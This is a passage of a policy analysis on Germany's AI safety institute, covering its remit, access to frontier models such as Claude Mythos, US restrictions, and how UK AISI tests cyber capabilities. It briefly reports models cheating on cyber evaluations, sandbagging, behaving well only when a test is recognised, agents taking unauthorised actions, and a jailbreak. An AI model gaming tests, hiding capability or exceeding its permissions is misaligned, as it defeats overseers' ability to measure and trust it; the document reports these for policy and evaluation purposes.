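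The BSI has also said that the institute's design excludes regulation and market surveillance, meaning checks on whether products already on sale obey the law. Pralle and colleagues welcome this as a promising sign, but it does not determine how developers regard the BSI itself. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, called the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient in October 2026, under a headline in which the BSI accuses AI providers of a lax attitude to IT security. A cybersecurity agency should be free to make that criticism, but it is awkward for the BSI to do so while supplying half of an institute that hopes for these companies' voluntary cooperation.

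### The second phase

The government has announced that it will expand the institute's subject matter and capacity in a second phase. Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) at the Digital Ministry, had already indicated that it would become a broader institution. The ministry calls the approach modular, which suggests that it wants to add subjects one at a time rather than wait until it can open a complete institute.

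Adding subjects in this way makes sense only if the institute's capacity also grows. The institute could add biological risks to its description without hiring anyone, but its present staff would then have less time for cyber risks and no biologist to do the new work. More capacity requires money and posts, which an announcement alone does not provide. The government seems to have given no date for the second phase and no condition that would start it.

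The meaning of "broader" is also unclear. The Council began with cybersecurity, so an institute that also covered biological weapons and mass manipulation would be broader, and so would one that also covered data protection and AI in hospitals. Bitkom could welcome the first expansion and would reject the second. The government's wording fits both, which may be why it caused so little argument at the launch.

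### What the institute had done by December 2026

The Digital Ministry has confirmed talks with partner institutes, but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of a named head, advertised posts, publications or completed tests. Pralle and colleagues still treated the scope of the mandate and the legal form as open when they updated their analysis in mid-October.

The institute may have been active despite its silence. Work on unreleased models is confidential, advice to the Council may be secret, and staff who remain at their old agencies can test a model without anyone outside noticing. Three months is also a short time for a public body.

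Even so, naming a head and advertising jobs would reveal no secrets, and Bitkom would look for these signs of progress first. By early December the German institute was about fourteen weeks old, while the British taskforce had recruited its first well-known researchers in about eleven weeks. Germany had chosen to start with existing staff, but specialists considering a job in Berlin do not yet know who would lead the institute, and developers do not know whom to trust with their models.

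### The dispute over scope

Most participants in the German debate agree that the institute should do science and not regulate. Pralle and colleagues see opinion converging on that point. The disagreement is about subjects, and the main positions are quite far apart:

| Position | Subjects it includes | Subjects it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council, June 2026 | Mainly the effects of advanced models on German cybersecurity | Not stated |
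| First phase, from August 2026 | Cyber risks and loss of control | Left open for the second phase |
| Kira | AI-supported threats to national security | The social consequences of AI in general |
| Bitkom | Offensive cyber capabilities, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, mass manipulation | Labour law, consumer protection, data protection, AI ethics |
| DFKI researchers, as Wählisch describes their view | Also privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement | Not stated |

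In all four of Bitkom's subjects, one model could do damage on a national scale. Offensive cyber capabilities would let attackers break into many systems at once. A model might help people develop weapons of mass destruction that they could not develop alone. Loss of control could affect every organisation that uses the same model. Mass manipulation means influencing large numbers of people, for example before an election.

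Bitkom wants the institute's remit to stay narrow because other bodies are already responsible for workers, consumers and personal data, and the institute would duplicate their work. It also thinks the institute needs a reputation for technical excellence to hire good people and persuade developers to cooperate, and that this reputation would be harder to build if the institute took positions on every social question about AI.

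Pralle and colleagues also argue that even uncertainty about the institute's scope does harm. A company deciding whether to show the institute an unreleased model has to consider that the institute may be a scientific partner this year but take on matters closer to regulation next year. In their view, a cautious company will assume the worst and keep its model to itself.

The broader idea comes from researchers who proposed an institute in October 2025, before anyone in Berlin was discussing Mythos. According to CERTAIN, their concept for a German AI Safety Institute (DAISI) is by Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, Johann Laux of Oxford and Markus Langer of Freiburg. Its guiding principle, which many of Bitkom's members would support, is that an institute should enable the use of AI and not slow it down.

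Baum describes the structure as "a roof with interfaces". The institute would connect existing institutions, including standards bodies, frontier developers, German industry, universities, the BSI, the Federal Network Agency and the political world. For a question about AI in hospitals, for example, it could bring in people who already work on that, so it would not have to employ an expert on every subject.

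Wählisch contrasts Bitkom's idea of an AI institute, a specialist laboratory for the dangers of frontier models, with the researchers' idea of a public institution that examines how AI affects people and organisations throughout society. The best argument for the broader version is that most people will encounter AI in a job application, a doctor's surgery or a benefits office long before they encounter it in a cyberattack. Models that are not at the frontier can still do harm there, for example by rejecting the wrong applicant. If the state pays for technical experts on AI, it seems odd to forbid them to study the uses that affect most citizens.

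Bitkom and other industry associations respond that existing institutions already handle these questions competently. Germany has data protection authorities, labour courts and consumer protection bodies, and the AI Act contains special rules for many uses of AI in employment, public services and law enforcement.

Supporters of a broad remit can reply that a body responsible for a problem may be unable to investigate it. A data protection authority, for example, may have every legal power it needs but no way to find out whether a large model can reproduce private information from its training data. Answering that question requires much the same skills and equipment as testing a model for security. The claim that others deal with the problem competently is therefore the weakest part of the industry's case, because they may handle the law well but not the testing.

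But this reply does not require a broad institute. Bitkom itself suggests that government units working on related subjects should draw on the institute's technical expertise. It has competitiveness and data centres in mind, but a data protection authority could ask for help in the same way. The institute would run the test, and the authority would decide what the result meant for privacy. This is quite close to the researchers' interfaces, so the two camps may differ less in practice than in their lists of subjects.

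They disagree more about how the institute should relate to existing research. Bitkom wants the institute's research mandate clearly separated from those of existing institutions, while Baum wants the institute to connect them. The main difficulty with Baum's plan is confidentiality, because a developer that lends the institute an unreleased model will not want it shared with half a dozen universities. A network could work well on published models and on better test methods, but the most sensitive tests would still need a small team in one place.

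Both camps also have a stake in the outcome. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the large international technology firms, and many of them would prefer that a new state body not examine how they use AI on employees and customers. The researchers come from institutions that would be natural partners in the network they propose, and could expect projects and influence from it. These interests do not refute the arguments, but they help explain what each camp proposes.

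For the first few years, the case for a narrow institute is stronger. The staff are borrowed, the budget is unknown, and the institute still has to win the confidence of developers. If it spread its work over hospitals, employers and police forces, it would probably do all of it badly. The case weakens as the institute grows, particularly if other authorities lack the technical help they need. The government could reduce uncertainty about the remit now by naming subjects that the institute will not take on in the second phase. That would reassure developers more than another statement that the remit will broaden.

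Mass manipulation would remain a difficult topic under either plan. Bitkom counts it as a matter of national security, but studying how a model influences voters soon raises ethical questions about free speech and legitimate persuasion, which Bitkom wants to keep out of the institute's work. The institute could measure how persuasive a model is and let others decide which uses are acceptable.

### Which models count

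Besides a list of dangers, the institute needs a way to decide which models to examine. The easiest solution would be to borrow the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are subject to extra duties. These are versatile models with capabilities at or near the most advanced level. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers already know the category and the EU AI Office uses it, so the institute would not have to invent and defend its own definition.

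Pralle and colleagues argue that this would be too narrow for an institute concerned with national security. They give the example of genome language models. An ordinary language model learns from text to predict which words are likely to come next. A genome language model learns in a similar way from many genomes, with the DNA written as sequences of four letters. It learns which patterns tend to occur together and can then propose new sequences that follow them.

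Biologists can use such a model to study diseases or design useful organisms, but somebody could also use one to help design a dangerous pathogen. The model would not have to hold a conversation, write software or do anything else people associate with powerful AI. It could therefore fall outside the general-purpose category, which the AI Office supervises, and still be as dangerous as a much larger model inside it.

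To turn a sequence on a computer into a working pathogen, someone would still need skill and equipment. The institute would have to test how much a genome model would really help. But if its remit excluded such models from the start, nobody at the institute would have the job of testing them.

Bitkom's formula has a gap here. Bitkom wants the institute to study the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, but also to study *frontier* models. A genome model is clearly relevant to such misuse but may not count as a frontier model. Which dangers to study and which models to study are separate decisions, and an institute with a short list of dangers may still need to look at several kinds of model.

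Pralle and colleagues also want a definition that does not depend on a particular technology. The institute should be able to examine both models that anyone can download and models that a company keeps on its own servers, and its remit should still apply if developers abandon current designs. This is sound advice, because a pathogen is equally dangerous whichever kind of model helped design it, and a definition written around today's language models could be out of date before the permanent institute opens.

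Defining "frontier" as the best model at any given function would be too broad. It would include the best weather model, chess program and system for reading X-rays, and the institute could spend years on models that pose no danger. The definition therefore has to refer to the harm a model could do as well as how advanced it is.

The institute could limit its work by monitoring many kinds of model and fully testing only the few that gave real cause for concern. Monitoring would mean reading about a new model and asking a few experts whether it could cause serious harm, which takes fairly few resources, while full tests take many. A specialised biological model might get a full test while a larger and more famous chatbot did not.

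Even that would require someone who could recognise a worrying genome model. The first phase draws on a cybersecurity agency and a network regulator, and their staff are likely to notice mainly the dangers they already understand, however broadly the government words the remit.

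## How the institute can get models to test

AISI Deutschland cannot require developers to give it anything, so its staff can test only publicly available models and those that developers agree to share. In 2026 the American government began to influence who could access the most capable American models, so a developer's consent may no longer be enough.

### Levels of access

Testers describe their access to a model with terms from software engineering. With "black box" access they see only inputs and outputs, with "white box" access they see everything inside the model, and "grey box" access is somewhere in between. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) applies these terms to closed models, which outsiders can use only through interfaces that the developer controls. It also matters to an institute whether the model's safeguards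 are on and whether the model is already on the market.

| Form of access | What the testers get | What they can learn | Do they need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use (black box) | Answers to their questions and basic documentation | What an ordinary user can make the model do | No |
| Partial view inside (grey box) | Also the probabilities behind an answer, the option to train the model further on their own data, and fuller documentation | Abilities and weaknesses that ordinary questions miss | Yes |
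| Full view inside (white box) | Also the weights (the numbers that training produced), the training data and the developer's internal findings | How the model arrives at its answers, and probably the most accurate picture of its risks | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run, change and inspect | Much of what a full view shows, but without the training data or internal findings | No, once the developer has published them |
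| Safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who got round its safeguards | Yes, for closed models |
| Unreleased version | Any of the above, before launch | Dangers that the developer can still deal with before the public has the model | Yes |

Testing a model through public access provides limited information about its abilities. When a model fails at a dangerous task, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability, a safeguard stopped it, or the question was poor. For example, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A BSI official who used an ordinary account to ask Fable 5 to attack a practice network might therefore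 be testing Opus 4.8.

Partial access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, helps testers detect rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every hundred attempts. A tester who asks ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, while a million users asking once each would see it about ten thousand times. A tester who can read the probabilities may notice after a few attempts how close the model came to giving the harmful answer. Testers who can also train the model further can learn what a determined attacker could get out of it with some effort.

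Full access to a model matters most when testing for loss of control. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would pass any number of behavioural tests, but examining its internals at least gives testers another place to look for evidence. Hurel and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that testers who see only inputs and outputs can misjudge why a model gave an answer.

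Downloadable models are the easiest to test, and the institute needs no permission to inspect their internals. But criminals can also download them and train away the safeguards. If testers find a serious danger after publication, they can warn people but cannot recall the copies. Access before release therefore matters even more for these models than for closed ones, which the developer can still change or switch off.

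### Why developers agree to tests

A developer benefits from letting outsiders test an unreleased model. Outside testers can confirm the developer's own results, which customers and governments would otherwise have to take on trust, and they add staff and methods that the company may lack. They may also notice problems that people working under commercial pressure have missed. A state institute may know things that no company does, such as how hostile intelligence services currently break into networks.

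Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also formally commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The code does not define "sufficient", and Hurel and colleagues report that there is no agreed interpretation. The code also does not require companies to choose a German institute as their evaluator.

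In return, developers want security and discretion. Hurel and colleagues list dangers such as theft of the model, leaked passwords, and access that stays open after the test has ended. Outsiders could also reconstruct a model's abilities from its answers, and testers who find a way round the safeguards must keep it secret. Among other remedies, they suggest giving testers only the access that a particular test requires, and only for a limited time. Google supported the project and frontier developers took part in its workshops, so the paper is a good guide to what developers fear, but perhaps a less reliable one to how much access they should give.

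These demands are awkward for an institute whose staff sit in two agencies. The institute will probably need a secure place to work and a short list of people who may enter before a developer lends it anything sensitive. The BSI's experience of protecting government networks should help. The institute also has no track record. UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, so a company deciding whether to lend it another could see how it had treated the earlier ones.

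Developers can also gain publicity from a government test. Wählisch points out that a company can mention the test in its report on a new model without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded. The institute could make a short public summary a condition of every test. This would be sensible, but a new institute that needs its first models is in a weak position to insist on it.

### Germany and Claude Mythos

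Anthropic has used the Mythos name for several models, so readers can easily confuse who received which. In April 2026 it gave a preview version to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. By June Anthropic also had Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter a model of the same class for general use. Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September.

Few Europeans were in the first group with access to the preview. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report, twelve technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, were allowed to check their software with it, and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name also had access. American government agencies were reportedly involved too. UK AISI could test the model, but the German government could not.

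Plattner, the BSI's president, said in April that her agency had not been able to test Mythos but had gained insights into how it worked from talks with the developers (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, which put Germany only slightly ahead of its neighbours. Through talks, an agency can learn what sort of flaws a model finds and prepare a warning, but it cannot verify the developer's account.

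On 29 April, Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, urged the EU authorities to seek access to Mythos for European banks, according to Reuters' *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). Only some American banks had access at the time. Theurer wanted banks to be able to find and close gaps in their own software, whereas a government test needs to show what an attacker could do to the whole country.

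Access seemed to be widening in early June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. A day later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 organisations. The new ones were based in 15 countries and worked in fields such as power and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, so they may have included German companies, but that would not have allowed the German government to run its own tests.

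### The American restriction of June 2026

On 12 June, four days after the National Security Council decided to create the institute, Anthropic announced that the American government, citing national security, had ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked access the next day, according to dpa's *Minister* (2026), and ITPro reported that the company suspended the models for all users.

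The immediate dispute was about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The American government thought adversaries might exploit it, while Anthropic described it as potential and narrow. A broader policy also lay behind the order. Ten days earlier, the White House had published an executive order that gives the government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. The threshold for including a model is classified.

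Interior Minister Dobrindt responded on 16 June that Germany had to catch up in AI and be able to help shape new technology, because otherwise "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims". He expected that China might soon have comparable capabilities, and thought it better for Europe to develop its own than to rely on partners and friends. A spokesman for the European Commission said that its talks with Anthropic would continue, and that such technology was increasingly "a strategic asset".

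Dobrindt's answer was mainly about building models, which is a reasonable response to losing a supplier but helps less with testing. Even if Europe had a model as capable as Mythos, attackers could still use an American or Chinese one, and Germany would still need to know what that model could do. The German authorities also lost little because of the order, since according to dpa they had never had access to Mythos. The Germans it did affect were users of Fable 5 and any companies that Anthropic had admitted to its partner programme.

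Britain, a close US ally, asked for an exemption from the order and Washington refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Export experts doubted that the order was lawful, because foreign customers use these models remotely and nobody physically exports anything. A court might eventually have accepted that argument, but too late to give a tester access in June.

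The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to dozens of companies and partners the government trusted, according to giga.law's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. His department removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In Germany, ntv's *US-Regierung gibt Blockade von Anthropics KI-Modellen auf* (2026) reported this the next morning.

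ITPro reported that Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its safeguards and offered the American government more early access. The government could get this because it could shut down the company's foreign business overnight. Germany has no comparable power over an American developer, so it has to offer something useful instead.

### Where German access stands

Germany still had no access to Mythos after the restriction ended, because Anthropic offered it only to approved partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that new partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models need the American government's approval. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagree. If the sources are right, the BSI would have to persuade the American government as well as Anthropic.

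The nearest thing to German access is that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks. *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (The News International, 2026) reported the Commission's confirmation. By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version, and ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1. ENISA's findings could be valuable to the BSI, but ENISA's access does not let German officials run their own tests.

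As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record that the BSI or AISI Deutschland has received any version of Mythos. The last clear public statement, from June, was that Germany had no access and was in talks. Germany may have made a confidential arrangement since then, as governments often keep such arrangements quiet. When a member of the British parliament asked in January which developers had given UK AISI their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing.

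### Britain's difficulties in September

The British institute has the record and contacts that the German one lacks, but it too had trouble getting a model in September. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations received the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that the company declined to submit the model.

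On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior American official called this standing policy for every new frontier model. The withholding had at first looked like one company's decision, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. If testers have to wait until after a launch, they can no longer influence it.

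On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI would keep its early access after all, following close work with the Americans. He was "very confident" that it would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

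Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected foreign institutes to have more trouble getting early access to models. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so institutes that depend on this access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He thinks no serious British strategy could rely on UK AISI for more than another two years. The October agreement is evidence against the most pessimistic version of his forecast, but a minister had to lobby to get it.

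Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Greater capacity is a better argument for foreign testing than friendship, because it gives Washington a reason to want the results, but Germany cannot yet make that argument. The American centre also has its own agreements with the main developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have renegotiated theirs, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A German institute that offered only to repeat the American tests would have little to bargain with.

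### The Federal Network Agency and confidential information

Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may not confide in an enforcement authority. This concern applies especially to the Federal Network Agency, which can ask the European Commission to act.

The Bundesnetzagentur's enforcement role comes from the KI-MIG, the German law that implements the AI Act. The law took effect on 29 July 2026, about a month before the institute's launch, and made the agency a market surveillance authority, the national contact point for the Act and the central office for complaints. The agency now monitors certain AI systems in critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers, and checks for practices that the Act prohibits. It also helps other German authorities with difficult decisions. The financial supervisor and the media authorities remain responsible for their own sectors.

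None of this lets the agency act directly against a company for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces. However, Article 88(2) of the Act allows a national market surveillance authority to ask the Commission to use its powers over the providers of such models, if this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own work.

Suppose a developer lends the institute an unreleased model, and testers from the Federal Network Agency find that one of the model's safeguards is weak. Some months later, their colleagues in market surveillance examine a German company's power grid control software, which uses the finished model. They hear about the weakness and ask the Commission to look into the developer, so the developer's decision to volunteer for a test has helped to start a case against it.

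The agency's ordinary work would do little to reassure a worried lawyer. It passes complaints on to other authorities where necessary. It also keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure and may send information from it to the Commission, under the text in the Bundestag's committee report on the law, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). That provision does not cover models on loan to the institute, but it shows that sending information to the Commission is part of the agency's job.

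The official assurance that the institute does not regulate makes its tasks clear, but leaves open what an employee of the Federal Network Agency may do with information learned at the institute, which a developer would want to know. Even if the institute kept its promise never to open a proceeding, another department of the same agency could open one.

But the danger is smaller than it may sound, because the agency can only make a request and has to show that it needs to make it for its own work. The Commission can also investigate a provider without Germany's help, and a developer that complies with the Act has less to fear.

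The Mythos cases suggest that enforcement powers have not been decisive so far. The BSI has such powers in information security, yet it was the only one of the eight European agencies that had been in contact with Anthropic. ENISA received Mythos 5 after talks between Anthropic and the Commission, which enforces the Act against model providers. UK AISI has no enforcement powers and did not get Mythos 5.1. These are only a few cases, and ENISA's model was already in use, which made it less sensitive than an unreleased one. Still, American policy seems to have mattered more than the European agencies' legal powers.

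Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings about frontier risks with the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and withhold anything about a particular developer that could be used in a proceeding. This could work for a permanent institute with its own staff, but not in the first phase, when the institute consists of people from those two agencies, who would already know the findings. The best substitute would be to choose testers who do no enforcement work, give them separate computer systems, and forbid in writing any use of their findings in a proceeding. The government does not seem to have published such rules.

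The proposal has a drawback even for a permanent institute. If a test shows that a model can break into a control system used by German waterworks, the BSI needs to know which system and how. A general remark about cyber risks would not help it warn anyone. An exception for serious and immediate danger, agreed with the developer before the test, would let the institute share those details. Developers might dislike the exception, but they would know about it before lending a model. Even a general finding might reveal whose model was tested, because few companies build frontier models.

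It would be better to settle the rules on confidential information before the institute first requests an unreleased model. The KI-MIG requires the government to review the new structure of authorities within 18 months, by late January 2028, but that review concerns enforcement of the AI Act, not the institute. It would also come late for discovering that developers were not sharing their models.

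### OpenAI's lobbying and the cost of goodwill

At least one frontier developer has formally supported a German institute. On 5 August 2026, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary registered its lobbying on the subject with the Bundestag. The one-sentence entry in the lobby register, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), says that OpenAI supports creating an AI safety institute in Germany and contributes its experience from abroad.

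This is mildly encouraging for access, since a company that lobbies for a tester would look odd if it then refused to work with it. But OpenAI does not promise in the entry to lend a model, and it has its own interests. It may influence the rules by offering advice while they are still open. The government should listen to OpenAI on practical matters such as secure testing, but be more careful with its advice on what the institute may publish.

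Dependence on goodwill could also make the institute timid, as Wählisch fears, but the British case is weak evidence for this. In the summer UK AISI reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents, and within weeks Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. Retaliation is a poor explanation, because OpenAI still gave UK AISI GPT-6 Astra. According to the Financial Times, British officials thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration.

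The British testers published their criticism anyway, which is some evidence that dependence need not silence an institute. In Germany, Plattner was also willing to criticise the industry's voluntary commitments in October. But as far as the public record shows, the BSI had no access to Mythos to lose. The pressure would be greater once the institute had a regular supply of unreleased models and a minister who was proud of it. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect, because they couldn't tell whether the institute had softened its criticism in a confidential report.

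Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and he wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. The institute would then have much less reason to keep developers happy. But Germany could not easily do this alone, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and a German law would not stop the US government from telling an American company to keep its model in the United States.

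A more modest protection would be to agree on publication rules before each test, so that a developer could not bargain over them after seeing the results. The institute could also start with downloadable models, which it can test without asking developers for access. Careful public work on these models would show developers what its staff can do, and would give the institute something to publish if a company refused access to its next model.

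## How an advanced model is tested

Testers who have a copy of a model must first choose one kind of harm to look for, because no test covers danger in general. They then build exercises that resemble that harm, let the model attempt them under controlled conditions, and judge what the results mean outside the laboratory. DE-AISI does not seem to have published any test methods of its own, so the best guide to the work its staff will do is what UK AISI has published about its cyber tests.

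### From a threat to a score

To evaluate a model, testers first have to describe a threat precisely. "Cyberattacks" is too vague to test. A better description is "someone without much training uses the model to take over a company's network", which specifies the attacker, the form of help and the kind of damage. Different attackers also require different tests, because an amateur needs a model that can do nearly the whole job, while a foreign intelligence service might gain more from one that only speeds up the hardest part.

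The testers then turn the threat into tasks that a computer can mark. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a format borrowed from hacking competitions, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI (2024) used exercises in which the flag was the same every time, so a program could check whether the model had found it. Each exercise tests a particular skill. To see whether a model can combine many skills, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a long series of actions.

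Such tasks take a long time to write. By November 2024 the AI Security Institute had put thousands of staff hours into its test suites. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. In May 2024 the best models solved more than half of a set of exercises meant for secondary school students. That result was interesting then, but a tester would learn nothing about a current frontier model from the same exercises.

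A language model by itself only produces text. To test it as an agent, testers connect it to a scaffold, software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. UK AISI's early scaffolds gave models a command line, a file editor and a way to run Python programs. For harder exercises, the scaffolds also included the specialised software that human competitors use. A poor scaffold makes a model look weaker than it is. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed environment that separates it from the testers' other systems.

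Testers also limit how long a model may work on a task, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With a higher limit, a model can try more approaches and correct more of its mistakes. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit changed the measured capability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. Two laboratories that set different limits could therefore report different scores for the same model on the same task. Testers also repeat each task, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time.

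A model can submit the correct flag without doing the intended work. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It looks for cheating with a monitor, which it checks against examples that people identified by hand. It treats the number of detected cases as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. Before anyone relies on a score, somebody should therefore read at least a sample of the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did.

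A success rate is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Ideally, professionals would attempt the same task with the same tools. Estimating how long an expert would need is cheaper, but if the estimate is off by half, every comparison based on it will be too.

The last step is to judge the real risk. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a success shows that the model can do at least this much. It is less clear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the budget may have been too small, the scaffold may have been too crude, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

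### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

In its May 2026 letter, the KI Bundesverband cited British tests of Claude Mythos, the model that worried German banks and ministers. The results are in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which covers the preview version that Anthropic announced on 7 April.

The testers first used capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. On the two harder levels, each model had five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level.

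They then tested the model on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the testers estimate that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps over the ten. The next best model, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps in ten attempts and never finished.

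Mythos Preview completed three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, or about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves about 124 for the seven failures, or just under 18 steps each. The failed runs therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 usually did, and about four fifths of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps came from the three complete runs.

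The share of full successes is the better measure of whether a model can take over a network by itself. A model that stopped after exactly 22 steps every time would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never take over the network. An amateur could do little with it, although a skilled attacker might finish the job by hand. A model that succeeds three times in ten is more dangerous when acting by itself, particularly if it can keep trying, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. In a real company, early failures might alert somebody, so an attacker could not count on having ten attempts.

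The success rate can also jump while the average moves much less. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing every step, and one failure ends the attempt. With a 96 per cent chance at each step, it would complete all 32 steps in about 27 per cent of attempts, rising to about 52 per cent of attempts with a 98 per cent chance. The success rate would nearly double, while the average number of steps completed would rise by only a third, from between 17 and 18 to about 23. Real steps are not equally hard, but the effect is similar, because small gains in reliability add up over a long task. A minister who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model had suddenly become twice as capable, while the average alone might not reveal that it could now complete the whole task in about half of its attempts.

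Ten attempts are also very few. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Opus 4.6's score of zero does not prove that it could never finish, since a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

The range had no active defenders and lacked security software that companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. The testers could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still worrying for Germany, where a small municipal utility with old software may well resemble the range more closely than a large bank does.

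The model could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial technology. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Its performance on the ranges was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and the testers expected it to do better with more.

### Results after April 2026

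About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

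By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the ranges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. It also describes the later Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on such benchmarks. The sceptics are probably right that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than the first headlines suggested. But the existence of a second capable model is hardly reassuring, and the lack of a catastrophe is little evidence of what a model can do if filters block its most dangerous uses.

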